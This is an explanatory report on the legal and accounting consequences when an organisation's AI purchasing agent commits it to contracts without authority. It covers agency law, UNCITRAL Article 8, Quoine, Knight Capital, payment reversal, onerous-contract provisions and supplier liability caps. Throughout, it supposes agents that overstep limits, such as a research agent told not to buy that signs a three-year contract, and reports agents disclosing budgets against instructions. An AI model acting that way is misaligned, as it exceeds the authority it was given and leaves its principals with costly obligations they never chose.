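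A person who signs a contract for a company without authority is usually liable to the other side for the loss. If the signer was software and the company isn't bound, the vendor may have nobody to claim from. A court applying agency law by analogy would therefore have good reason to interpret apparent authority broadly.

Wu suggests that the provider running the agent, unlike the agent's code, can hold delegated authority and exceed it. This solves the problem of legal personality, since a provider such as OpenAI is a legal person. But Wu is writing about access to websites, and treating every AI provider as its customers' purchasing representative would be a big leap.

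Kolt disagrees with Desai and Riedl mostly about prevention. Kolt doubts that the usual ways to control human agents, such as incentives and monitoring, will work on systems that act so fast and are so hard to interpret. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure. Desai and Riedl think online commerce already supplies much of what is needed. In their example, an agent finds a $399 phonograph and asks its user before buying it. The user can also have the bank send an alert for any payment over $250, and can dispute the charge later.

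Those protections suit phonographs well. For the support contract, the alert would have reported a $1,500 payment, and successfully disputing that payment would not by itself have ended the contract.

### Limits the vendor did not know about

Suppose the manager had told the agent "monthly plans only". On the tool account, this makes no difference, because a buyer can't escape a contract by showing that it had privately resolved not to sign one. On the agency account, the instruction removes the agent's actual authority but leaves its apparent authority intact. The company's delegated signing limits have the same weakness. They can justify disciplining an employee, but a vendor that has never seen them can usually ignore them. (Government bodies often benefit from a different rule.)

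The English case *Watteau v Fenwick* (1893) took this principle unusually far. The owners of a beerhouse had forbidden their manager to buy cigars, but he bought some on credit from a seller who thought the manager owned the business. The court made the owners pay. Lawyers have criticised the decision ever since, because the seller can't have relied on anything the owners did. The support vendor has a stronger case because it knew which company it was dealing with.

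A mistaken limit is even harder for the company to rely on. In Reid and colleagues' server-hardware example, the company corrected the limit from $20,000 to $10,000 while the agent was still negotiating. A human agent's actual authority normally continues until they have notice of the change. Lawyers could argue about whether updating a database gives notice to software that never checks it again. The seller probably wouldn't need to settle that question, because it knew about neither limit.

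A buyer may have a stronger case in court if the vendor knew about the agent's limit, or had clear reason to suspect one. The buyer can tell vendors in advance that its agent may not accept terms longer than a year, or the agent may reveal its limit during a negotiation. A vendor that knows an agent's authority ends at $10,000 can't reasonably rely on its agreement to pay $12,000. The message would have to be clear, however, because "We'd like to stay under $10,000" sounds like haggling.

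### Where the two accounts disagree

Both accounts usually lead to the same result. The main exceptions are when the organisation did nothing to suggest that the agent was allowed to buy, and when the vendor knew that the agent wasn't allowed to.

Suppose a company gives an agent a browser and an email address to compare suppliers, and tells it not to buy anything. The agent fills in a form in the company's name and accepts a three-year contract from a vendor that bills by invoice. The company has never dealt with this vendor.

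Under the agency account, the company is probably not bound. The agent had no actual authority, and the claim that it was acting for the company came from the agent, not the company. The vendor could argue that the company email address implied authority, but many people with company email addresses can't sign contracts.

If the agent is treated as a tool, the company is probably bound, because it deployed the software and an unexpected result is no defence. Its best reply under the Model Law would be that it used the agent for research, and so was not using it "for that purpose" when the agent signed. But UNCITRAL's test is who has the strongest link to the action, and nobody has a stronger link than the company.

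The table shows how the accounts would probably treat four versions of the three-year contract.

| Situation | Tool account | Agency account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manager allowed terms of up to three years | Bound | Bound, through actual authority |
| Manager privately ruled out long terms, but the company had honoured the agent's earlier purchases from this vendor | Bound | Bound, through apparent authority |
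| Research agent signed with a new vendor | Probably bound | Probably not bound |
| Vendor knew the agent could not accept long terms | Bound, unless another rule helps | Not bound |

In the last row, the other rule might be the doctrine of mistake or the Model Law's optional Article 8 on unexpected actions.

The tool account has more support in legal texts, including UNCITRAL's guide, the comments to UETA and the Restatement. A company therefore cannot safely rely on the defence that its research agent lacked authority. But judges often reason by analogy, and they would have little sympathy for a vendor that knowingly exploited an agent's lack of authority, whichever account they adopted.

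### What courts have decided so far

No reported ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to decide whether an organisation must honour a purchase that its AI agent made without authority. Two better-known decisions address questions close enough to this one that they can be mistaken for rulings on it.

After a grandmother's death in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. But the airline did not allow applications after travel, and it refused to refund the difference. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

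The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation by the airline and did not find that the chatbot had made a contract. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on its answer. Desai and Riedl describe the software as having promised a price that the airline did not want to offer, which makes the case sound like a contract dispute.

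The distinction matters because a claim for negligent misrepresentation requires proof of carelessness and compensates people for relying on false information. The support vendor would instead claim the payments the company had agreed to make, without having to prove that the company was careless.

*Moffatt* gives some support to the tool account. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. But the decision doesn't bind other courts, and it involved a seller's chatbot, not a buyer's agent.

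*Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026) involved a shopping agent, the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which can buy things on Amazon for its users. Amazon objected, and in March 2026 a federal district court used the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, to order Perplexity to stop. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set that order aside. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes the case as raising a question of first impression, meaning the court had no earlier ruling directly on the point.

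The judges concluded that the user "accesses" Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. Their reasoning depended on how Comet works, although the conclusion resembles the tool account. Wu explains that the assistant operated through the browser on the user's computer, so Perplexity did not communicate directly with Amazon's servers. The court left open whether a provider with more control over its agent might count as accessing the site itself, and many agents now run on their providers' servers.

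More importantly, the court decided who was accessing a website, not who had agreed to buy anything. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) warns against reading the ruling too broadly, because it does not protect AI providers from claims in contract or tort. The ruling also gives little help to a company that wants to get out of a three-year subscription and, if anything, is more likely to be cited by the vendor.

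### Accepting an unauthorised deal afterwards

Even if the agent had no authority, the company can become bound by accepting the contract later. Lawyers call this ratification, and it has the same effect as if the company had authorised the deal from the start.

An organisation can ratify a contract without signing anything if its conduct reasonably indicates consent. If the manager discovers the three-year term in the second week and says nothing for two months, a court may treat the silence as acceptance, particularly if the vendor has been setting up the service in the meantime. Using the product is stronger evidence, and a company that moves all its customer queries onto the new system will struggle to argue that it never wanted the contract. Paying an invoice can also ratify the deal, since people don't usually pay for things they intend to reject.

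The company generally has to know the important facts before it can ratify the contract. The agent's own payment for the first month would not ratify it, because nobody at the company knew about it. A payment by a clerk who saw only "monthly fee, $1,500" would be weak evidence that the company had accepted 36 monthly fees. But if the clerk's manager had a copy of the contract and chose not to open it, a court might decide that the company had accepted the risk of whatever it contained.

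A company also can't ratify only the parts of an agreement it likes. It can't keep the product for three months at the three-year price, then reject the other 33 months, unless the vendor agrees.

Automatic payment makes ratification harder to assess. The company's accounting software might pay twelve of the support invoices before anyone looked at the contract. The vendor could fairly say that a year of payments without complaint looked like consent. On the tool account, those payments are the company's own acts, but no person knew what they were for. While drafting the Model Law, UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to establish what a party intends or knows when software acts for it. One suggestion was to look at how the party had designed the system and put it into operation, but UNCITRAL left the question to judges.

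Ratification fits software awkwardly because it assumes that someone acted as the company's agent. If the law treats the software strictly as a tool, there is no unauthorised agent and so nothing to ratify. Conduct that might otherwise count as ratification would still help the vendor, though, as evidence that the company had agreed to the contract or regarded the click as its own.

A company that wants to contest the contract should therefore object promptly, stop using the product and reserve its rights if it pays any further invoices. It also has to tell the agent to stop using the product, because a letter rejecting the contract will be less convincing if the agent is still loading customer queries into the vendor's system.

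## What can be undone and at what cost

Whether or not a contract binds the company, somebody soon has to work out what it would cost to get out of it. A company can nearly always pay to get out of a purchase, so the common warning that agents can spend money or sign contracts "irreversibly" is seldom literally true of purchases. But the price can be very high, and it often rises by the hour.

### Degrees of reversibility

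Cancelling a monthly plan with no minimum term costs only the current month's fee. Some contracts let the buyer leave for a fee, as in the version of the support tool example where the company paid $9,000 to leave. Others, typically including contracts for reserved cloud capacity, give the buyer no right to leave.

Even then, the company can refuse to continue. The seller can sue, but courts usually make the company pay damages rather than keep using a product it doesn't want. So leaving a contract costs money even when there is no exit fee, and the two sides negotiate the amount partly based on what a court would award.

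The option to cancel for free can also expire. If an agent starts a 14-day trial of a tool that then becomes a $12,000 annual contract, cancelling costs nothing on day 14 and up to $12,000 on day 15. The agent may have finished its task in an afternoon and never run again, leaving nobody to track the deadline.

A few consequences of a purchase are irreversible. If the agent uploaded customer records during the trial, cancelling the subscription doesn't undo their disclosure to the vendor's staff. A right to a refund is worth little if the seller has gone bankrupt.

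### Why cancelling gets dearer

When a buyer backs out of a binding contract, American courts generally try to put the seller in the financial position it would have reached if the buyer had gone ahead. For goods made to order, that comes to roughly:

cost of cancelling ≈ seller's expected profit + seller's costs so far − what the seller can salvage

Suppose an agent orders 60 desks in an unusual size for $30,000. The seller would spend $24,000 making and delivering them, so it expects a profit of $6,000.

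| When the company cancels | Seller's costs so far | Salvage | Cost of cancelling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An hour after the order | $0 | $0 | $6,000 |
| After the seller buys timber | $8,000 | $6,000 | $8,000 |
| After it also hires a metalworker to make the legs | $15,000 | $6,000 | $15,000 |
| After it builds the desks | $23,000 | $9,000 | $20,000 |

In the first hour, most sellers would probably agree to cancel the order to keep the customer. Cancelling becomes expensive once the seller has hired a metalworker, because the seller then has its own contract to honour and can't sell half-finished legs to anyone else. After the company accepts delivery, it owes the full $30,000 and has to find its own buyer for 60 odd-sized desks.

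Ordinary stock is cheaper to return because the seller can resell it. But a seller that set aside its last 60 desks may have turned another customer away.

Software on the seller's side speeds this up. If the seller's agent books the metalworker within a minute of receiving the order, the company loses the first hour, when a person might have noticed the mistake and cancelled cheaply.

Subscriptions are different. The support vendor spends very little extra to serve one more customer, so it saves very little when that customer leaves, and its legal claim is close to the full $54,000 from the start. But because serving the customer costs it so little, the vendor may well accept a few months' fees to settle.

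### Contracts made by mistake

A company may avoid the exit price if a court sets the contract aside for mistake. Commitment drift usually involves a mistake by only one side, which lawyers call unilateral mistake. Courts are reluctant to help in these cases because the other side has often done nothing wrong.

The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, allows relief if the buyer was mistaken about a basic assumption behind the contract, the mistake hurts the buyer badly, and the buyer did not bear the risk of it. The buyer must also show that the seller caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

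A commitment is easiest to undo when the error is plain from the offer itself. In the English case *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), sellers of hare skins quoted a price per pound, although the trade and the earlier negotiations had used a price per piece. The court wouldn't let the buyer hold the sellers to that price, because the buyer must have realised there was a mistake.

The support contract is much harder to challenge. Other customers presumably choose three-year terms, so the vendor had no reason to suspect a mistake. The company also arguably took the risk when it let software accept terms that no employee would read. It is also unclear what the mistake was, because the agent accepted a minimum term stated in the contract, and the manager, who had a false belief about the purchase, never saw the contract.

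English law is stricter, because the mistake has to concern a term of the contract. In *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus* (2008), an employee got a date wrong when calculating a shipping claim and settled it on that basis. The other side noticed the mistake and kept quiet. The settlement stood, because the date was only the employee's reason for agreeing to it. An agent that orders 300 chairs after misreading a headcount makes much the same error.

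Under Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, as it appears in the West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, an individual who makes an error when dealing with someone else's electronic agent may be able to withdraw. The drafters' comments give the example of a buyer who types 1,000 instead of 100. The buyer can withdraw if the seller's software offered no chance to prevent or correct the error, and if they report it promptly, return the goods as instructed and haven't benefited from them.

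But this protects only human beings dealing with someone else's software. It doesn't cover a company whose own agent orders 1,000, because the drafters treat that as a "system error" and leave it mostly to the ordinary law of mistake.

The rule can even work against a company that deploys an agent. Suppose a freelance designer emails a quote to the company's purchasing agent and types $400 instead of $4,000. If the agent accepts immediately, without giving the designer a chance to correct the mistake, the designer can probably withdraw, and the company loses the deal.

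Another part of section 10 applies when a company and its supplier have agreed to use a procedure to detect errors. If only the supplier fails to follow it, the company can withdraw from an order whose error the procedure would have caught. That should help when software turns 100 into 1,000 on the way to the supplier. It probably wouldn't help with the support contract, because that reached the vendor exactly as the agent sent it.

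### Article 8 and two orders for laptops

UNCITRAL's Model Law deals with unexpected actions more directly, in Article 8. If the law attributes an automated system's action to one party, the other party can't rely on that action when two conditions are both met:

- The party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

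The article is optional, so a country can enact the Model Law without it. UNCITRAL explains that one view during the drafting was that existing law could already handle unexpected actions and that a separate rule might interfere with it. The article also applies "unless otherwise agreed", so a seller could write into its terms that buyers are bound by whatever their software does, and the buyer's agent would tick the box to accept.

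Suppose a company buys 20 laptops from the same dealer every quarter at $1,000 each, and then its agent orders 200. The company has a good case under Article 8 because it had no particular reason to expect an order for $200,000, and the dealer's own records show that the company bought 20 laptops every quarter.

The dealer might reply that everyone knows language models make mistakes. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin raises this difficulty, observing that "the unexpected is to be expected of AI". If courts generally accepted that argument, the first condition would almost never be met, and Article 8 would be useless for the systems it was mainly written for. UNCITRAL's guide suggests a narrower approach, in which the court considers whether the company could have expected this particular action at the time. A company can know that agents sometimes fail without expecting one to order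 200 laptops. Its position would be much worse if the agent had done the same thing in the previous quarter and nobody had fixed it.

The second condition depends heavily on the company's relationship with the supplier. A dealer that had never sold to the company before would have little reason to question an order for 200 laptops, because the company might have 200 employees. The same mistaken order could therefore be reversible with an old supplier but binding with a new one.

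Suppose the agent orders the usual 20 laptops at the usual price, but management has cut the quarter's budget to $5,000. The company owes $20,000, which is $15,000 more than it intended to spend. This case is harder for the buyer, and it is probably the more common kind of commitment drift. The order looks normal to the dealer, so the second condition fails even if the company is surprised by the bill.

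The result might change if the agent had revealed its budget. Gilbert + Tobin describe an experiment in which agents shopping for a phone routinely revealed their budgets despite instructions not to. A dealer that knew about the $5,000 budget could hardly deny having reason to suspect a mistake.

Article 8 can also remove a single term and leave the rest of the contract in place. For the support tool, the company might try to disown the three-year minimum and keep the monthly subscription. It would still have to show that the vendor should have known the term was unexpected, even though the vendor offers it to everyone.

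### Quoine v B2C2

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is probably the best-known decision on an automated deal that went wrong. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the standing offers on it, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program. The program stopped placing offers, and the existing ones ran out over the next six days.

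On 19 April, with hardly any offers left, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them at the best available price. That offer came from B2C2, a trading firm whose own software had too few market prices to work from and had defaulted to a preset price of 10 bitcoin per ether, when the going rate was about 0.04.

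In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the 12 or so bitcoin it would have received at the market rate. One of the two customers had only 13.5 bitcoin in its account, but the exchange had sold about 3,000 in its name.

Early the next morning, B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and moved the money back, and B2C2 sued.

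Quoine's terms stated that once the exchange had filled an order, "such an action is irreversible". Quoine had reversed the trades, so "irreversible" could only mean that it wasn't allowed to reverse them. It had also posted a warning that it might cancel trades at aberrant prices, but the court held that the warning wasn't part of the contract because users hadn't received enough notice of it.

The remaining argument was mistake. Four of the five judges held that the two customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, but had not been mistaken about any term of the trades. The majority still considered what B2C2 knew, in case the mistake did count. No one at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened, so the judges examined the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen, from when he wrote the program until the trades. They asked whether he knew, or ought to have known, that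 only a mistaken party would ever accept the price of 10 bitcoin, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that.

He wasn't; he had added the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 when the market had almost no orders. The trades were therefore valid, and Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling them. The trial judge had refused to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin because its price had risen so much since the trades, so B2C2 had to claim money instead.

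Jonathan Mance dissented. He thought a court should consider what an honest and reasonable trader would have concluded if they had known what was happening. Such a trader would obviously have concluded that there had been a breakdown, since Boonen himself called it one in an email. Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have let Quoine undo the trades because nobody had suggested that this would harm B2C2 or anyone else.

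The majority's approach has the advantage of certainty. Both sides had chosen to trade without a last look at the price, and they could have agreed on a rule for absurd prices. Certainty also matters because a trade can quickly involve other people. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had already used nine other exchanges to sell nearly a third of the bitcoin it had received.

But the majority wrote its test for deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. Developers don't program the specific prices a language model quotes. If a seller's agent accepts an absurd order, the agent's developers may never have thought about such orders, and the seller's staff may not know about this one. Under the majority's test, the seller would probably keep its windfall because nobody was watching. Mance's approach suits agents better, and Article 8 is closer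 to it, because a seller can lose the bargain over something it didn't know but ought to have known.

Neither approach would help the company that ordered 20 laptops at the normal price, because a reasonable dealer who knew everything about the order except the buyer's private budget would still think it was fine.

### Knight Capital

Quoine had no valid rule for cancelling absurd trades. American stock exchanges had one in 2012, but it gave the brokerage Knight Capital very little help. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the American market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), sets out the facts of the case, which did not involve AI.

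Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked. When the market opened on 1 August, that server ran an old program that could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares in another 74 companies that it didn't own and would need to buy. Staff made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to run the old program too. Knight lost over $460 million.

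The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in six, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. One of the six was Wizzard Software, whose shares had jumped from $3.50 to $14.76. The exchange cancelled only trades in those six stocks that were at least 30% above or below the opening price, according to Daily Maverick.

Exchanges cancelled so few of Knight's trades because their rules depended on price. The Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010) explains that exchanges could break a trade only if its price was at least a set distance from a reference price, usually the last sale. Most of Knight's trades were at fairly normal prices, so the exchanges could not cancel them even though everyone soon realised they were errors. The problem was the number of trades,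 as with an agent that buys ordinary laptops after the budget has run out.

Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, defended the rules by saying they gave the market certainty, according to CMS's *SEC* (2012). Her argument was reasonable, because the people who had traded with Knight needed to know whether they owned their shares.

Knight therefore had to undo its purchases by selling the shares. Popper (2012) reported that the company first put the loss at $440 million. The final loss of $460 million was about 7% of the $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, which is low compared with the cost of getting out of most contracts. Shares are among the easiest assets to resell, whereas the company with the support tool probably couldn't resell its subscription at all.

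### Getting a payment back

A company can also try to recover its money before settling the contract dispute. Its chances depend largely on how the agent paid. The rules below are American unless stated otherwise.

Card networks let a cardholder's bank reverse a payment, often up to about 120 days later, for reasons such as fraud, non-delivery or a duplicate charge. The accepted reasons do not include a purchase that a company's agent should not have made. A company that gave its agent the card will also struggle to claim fraud, because federal law defines unauthorised card use as use by someone without actual, implied or apparent authority, from which the cardholder receives no benefit.

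Business cardholders have weaker rights than consumers. The $50 cap on liability for unauthorised use covers business cards, although a company with ten or more employee cards from one issuer can agree to give it up. But only consumers have a legal right to dispute billing errors, so a company has to rely on its card agreement and the network's rules to dispute a charge.

Most business bank transfers fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has enacted. The company generally bears the cost of a payment if the sender had authority, or if the payment passed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the company had agreed with its bank. An exception covers some payments by outsiders, but not those a company's own agent makes with the login it was given.

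Once the seller's bank has accepted the transfer, the company generally needs that bank's agreement to cancel it. Even then, the company can cancel only if the payment was unauthorised, was a duplicate, or sent the seller money it wasn't entitled to. If the agent that accidentally ordered two laptops had instead ordered one and paid twice, the company could ask to cancel the second payment. But the seller accepted two orders, so it may well be entitled to both payments.

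Blockchain payments are the hardest to reverse. Once the network confirms a transfer, usually within seconds or minutes, no bank can reverse it, and the buyer gets the money back only if the recipient returns it. Issuers of some digital currencies can freeze funds, but they are unlikely to do so just because a buyer regrets a purchase.

| Payment method | How long reversal remains possible | Who bears an authorised but unwanted payment |
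| --- | --- | --- |
| Company card | Often months, for a listed reason | Company, unless the seller also broke the rules or the contract |
| Bank transfer | Until the seller's bank accepts it, with narrow exceptions | Company |
| Blockchain | Until the network confirms it | Company |

The last column hardly changes because these systems mainly protect people from thieves and bad sellers, and offer little protection from a representative the buyer chose.

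Whether a transaction can be technically reversed doesn't settle who is entitled to the money. The Singapore judges mention *Copytrack v Wall* (2018), in which Copytrack mistakenly sent an investor ether instead of its own, cheaper tokens. Nobody could reverse the transfer, but a Canadian court allowed Copytrack to trace and recover the ether. Quoine, by contrast, could easily change its customers' balances because they were entries in its own database, but a court later held that it had no right to do so.

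Other consumer protections rarely help a company either. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits consumers' losses from unauthorised debit-card payments and similar transfers, but doesn't cover business accounts. In the European Union, consumers can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, but a company gets a cooling-off period only if the seller agrees to one.

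### Refunds as a favour

Sellers sometimes give money back when they don't have to. AWS took about 71% off the DN42 bill, and Google waived Jesse Davies's charges entirely. Both cases had become public, which probably helped. Davies could also point out that Google had raised the cap on his account without asking.

Cloud providers can afford to forgive an unintended bill more easily than most sellers can. A few hours of computing cost the provider less than the price it charges, and a customer who stays for ten years is worth far more than one bill. A desk maker that has already paid for the timber can afford to give up less.

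A company is more likely to get a refund if it asks quickly, has already stopped the agent and can explain why the same thing won't happen again. A second runaway bill will be harder to explain. Providers may offer credit towards future use instead of cash, which is nearly worthless unless the company plans to stay with them.

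## What the organisation stands to lose

If nobody forgives the debt, the company must honour the unwanted contract until it ends or pay to leave. The published cases of agents overspending, such as the DN42 bill and the reconciliation loop, mostly involve cash spent quickly. Most of the losses below have no published AI case. They follow from accounting rules and from law made for human buyers.

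### A $500,000 contract in the accounts

Suppose a food company wants to test a new sauce and asks its agent to buy glass jars. The manager expects to need 100,000 jars and to spend no more than $60,000. One supplier charges $0.60 a jar with no minimum order. Another charges $0.50, but its terms require the buyer to take 50,000 jars a month for 20 months. The agent signs with the second supplier because its jars are cheaper. This saves $10,000 on the jars for the trial but commits the company to paying $500,000 in total.

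The commitment drift is $440,000, but the company's balance sheet doesn't change at first. Accountants generally don't record a contract as a debt when the supplier hasn't delivered anything and the buyer hasn't paid anything. The company records the debt as the supplier delivers, at $25,000 a month.

The budget is affected sooner. Suppose the company allows $400,000 a year for packaging, and boxes and labels normally cost $250,000. The jars cost $300,000, which leaves $100,000 for boxes and labels, so the manager has to find another $150,000 or pack fewer products. The accounts won't show what the company would otherwise have done with that money.

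Investors may not hear about the contract either. International accounting standards require companies to disclose commitments to buy property and equipment, but generally not commitments to buy ordinary stock such as jars. American listed companies have to describe material cash requirements from known contracts, but $500,000 is too small to be material at a large company. The finance department also can't disclose a contract it doesn't know about, and the only copy may be in the agent's email account.

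The company records the loss in its accounts when the contract becomes onerous. Under IAS 37, the international standard on provisions, a contract is onerous when its unavoidable costs exceed the benefits the company expects from it. The company records the loss as a provision, which is a liability for a cost it expects but can't yet state exactly. The IFRS Foundation's *Costs considered in assessing whether a contract is onerous* quotes the rule that unavoidable costs are the lower of the cost of fulfilling the contract and the compensation or penalties for not fulfilling it.

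An unwanted contract isn't necessarily onerous. While the company still hopes to sell a lot of sauce, it may well need a million jars.

In December the trial fails. The company has used the first two deliveries, and a third has just arrived. It could resell spare jars for $0.20 each, and the supplier would accept $200,000 to end the contract. The accountants work through the following steps:

1. Stock. The 50,000 jars in the warehouse cost $25,000 and would fetch $10,000, so the company writes off $15,000. KPMG (2022) explains that companies have to test related assets like these before they create a provision.
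2. Staying in. The remaining 850,000 jars would cost $425,000 and fetch $170,000, a loss of $255,000.
3. Getting out. The supplier wants $200,000.
4. Provision. Getting out is cheaper, so the company records $200,000.

| Date | Paid so far | Still to pay under the contract | Loss recorded so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 September, agent signs | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 30 November, after two deliveries | $50,000 | $450,000 | $0 |
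| 31 December, after the third delivery and the failed trial | $75,000 | $425,000 | $215,000 |
| Early January, after the company pays to leave | $275,000 | $0 | $215,000 |

At the end of November, the manager has spent less than the $60,000 limit and the accounts show no loss, although the company has owed the full amount for two months.

These figures leave out storage. The IFRS Foundation's 2020 amendment *Onerous Contracts* counts costs that relate directly to the contract, so renting extra warehouse space for the jars would make staying in the contract even more expensive.

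KPMG's *Do you have an onerous contract?* points out that a contract is not onerous if the company can end it without a penalty. A monthly plan for the support tool would therefore never need a provision, even if the tool turned out to be useless. The three-year plan, with its $9,000 exit fee, would need a provision of at most $9,000, even with $36,000 of payments left.

American accounting standards have no equally general rule for onerous contracts, but they require companies to record expected losses on firm commitments to buy inventory. A company would probably record the loss on the jars under either system, but under American standards it might not record the loss on an unwanted software subscription until it ended the contract or stopped using the software.

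### Obligations the price does not show

The agent should not have compared $0.50 with $0.60, because those prices are comparable only if the buyer can choose how many jars to take. Someone can calculate the dollar value of a minimum volume from the terms, but other obligations are harder to price.

Automatic renewal can put a company in debt without a new purchase. Suppose an agent takes out a one-year subscription for $24,000, which renews unless the company cancels at least 60 days before the end. After day 305, the company owes another $24,000. Software that only checks purchases will miss this debt, because the agent made the purchase ten months earlier.

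An exclusivity clause can conflict with another contract. If the company has already promised to buy 30,000 glass bottles a month from one supplier, and then accepts the jar supplier's terms requiring it to buy all its glass from them, it has to break one of the two contracts. An agent that has read only the jar supplier's contract can't detect the conflict.

The terms of a free service can include an indemnity. *Online Terms of Service Agreements with Open-Ended Indemnification Clauses* (2012), an opinion from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the government on law, describes a Department of Commerce employee who wanted to download free photographs from three websites. The employee had to tick a box accepting each site's terms. One site, MorgueFile, required users to cover, without limit, all losses and claims arising from their use of the site,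 including lawyers' fees.

Companies accept terms like these all the time and seldom hear of them again, so the expected cost is probably small. It is still odd to let software agree to them hundreds of times a year, since nothing normally appears in the accounts until a claim looks likely.

A company can become dependent on a vendor without signing a long contract. Suppose an agent subscribes to a $30,000-a-year customer database on a monthly plan, then moves all the company's records into it and connects a dozen other systems. A rival product costs the same, but switching would cost $60,000. The vendor can then raise its price by almost $20,000 a year, and staying will still be cheaper over three years. Commitment drift stays at zero because the company can legally leave at any time.

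Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) describes a related problem in which an integrator, a contractor that builds agent systems for companies, may favour a tool because of an alliance with its maker. The law firm suggests negotiating a right to migrate if a supplier materially changes its prices, terms or model performance. An agent that clicks through a vendor's standard terms won't get such a right.

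The closest documented AI case is probably Luna's hiring of two shop workers, which gave Andon Labs an employer's duties as well as a wage bill. Agents that accept online terms have almost certainly accepted indemnities too, but there seems to be no published case in which such an indemnity later cost the organisation money.

### What the AI supplier will pay

Under standard contracts, the company usually cannot make the supplier of its purchasing agent share the loss on the jars. According to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), the customer usually bears the risk of what the agent does, and may bear it even if the customer configured the agent correctly. Suppliers typically provide their software "as is", and many tell customers not to rely on its output, which for an agent includes its actions. Any indemnity suppliers offer usually covers little beyond intellectual property claims.

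The company may therefore have no claim. If it does have one, two more clauses limit what it can recover. One excludes lost profits and "consequential" (knock-on) losses. The other caps the supplier's total liability at the fees the company has paid, which Foley & Lardner note are often just a year's subscription.

Suppose the agent costs $2,000 a month and the contract caps liability at twelve months' fees. The company has lost $215,000 on the jars and another $40,000 in profit from a different product, which it had to delay because it was short of cash.

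| Item | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Payment to end the jar contract | $200,000 |
| Write-off on unused jars | $15,000 |
| Lost profit on the delayed product | $40,000 |
| Total loss | $255,000 |
| Loss remaining after the exclusion of lost profit | $215,000 |
| Most the supplier would pay under the cap | $24,000 |
| Least the company would bear | $231,000 |

The company bears at least 91% of the loss. If the cap is the fees paid so far, and the company has used the agent for only three months, the supplier would owe at most $6,000.

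Even that depends on the company proving whose fault it was. Foley & Lardner point out that a bad decision can come from the model, the data, the configuration or a lack of oversight, each of which may be the responsibility of a different party. They also warn that a waiver of consequential losses may rule out claims for excess stock, which would remove most of what the company could still claim. In the jar case, the supplier would surely argue that nobody had told the agent to avoid minimum volumes.

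Suppliers have a reasonable argument for the cap, because a business that charges $2,000 a month can't sensibly guarantee purchases of any size, and the customer decides what the agent can spend. Mayer Brown suggest that responsibility should follow control, but admit that this is often hard to apply because so many causes are outside any one party's complete control. On that principle, the food company should bear the loss on the jars, because it never stated a limit on volume. The supplier should bear more of the loss if its software had a setting for the maximum contract value but didn't enforce it, yet a cap based on fees treats both cases the same.

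Clifford Chance think customers that pay substantial sums can probably negotiate better terms. Integrators' contracts may include "super caps", which are higher liability limits for certain kinds of claim. Buyers of off-the-shelf tools may not have these options.

All three law firms describe typical contracts and hypothetical losses. No published case seems to show a customer recovering money from an AI supplier, or failing to, after an agent made an unauthorised purchase.

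### What insurance covers

Insurance probably won't pay for the jars either, and the main reason has little to do with AI. Liability insurance covers claims by others that the company harmed them. The money owed for the jars is the company's own debt, and liability policies commonly exclude money that the policyholder owes only because it agreed to pay.

That makes the best-known AI exclusions less important here than they might seem. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use. Since January 2026 it has offered three optional exclusions for generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from an insurance agents' association, sets out what they remove:

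- CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes libel.
- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from a separate policy for products and completed work.

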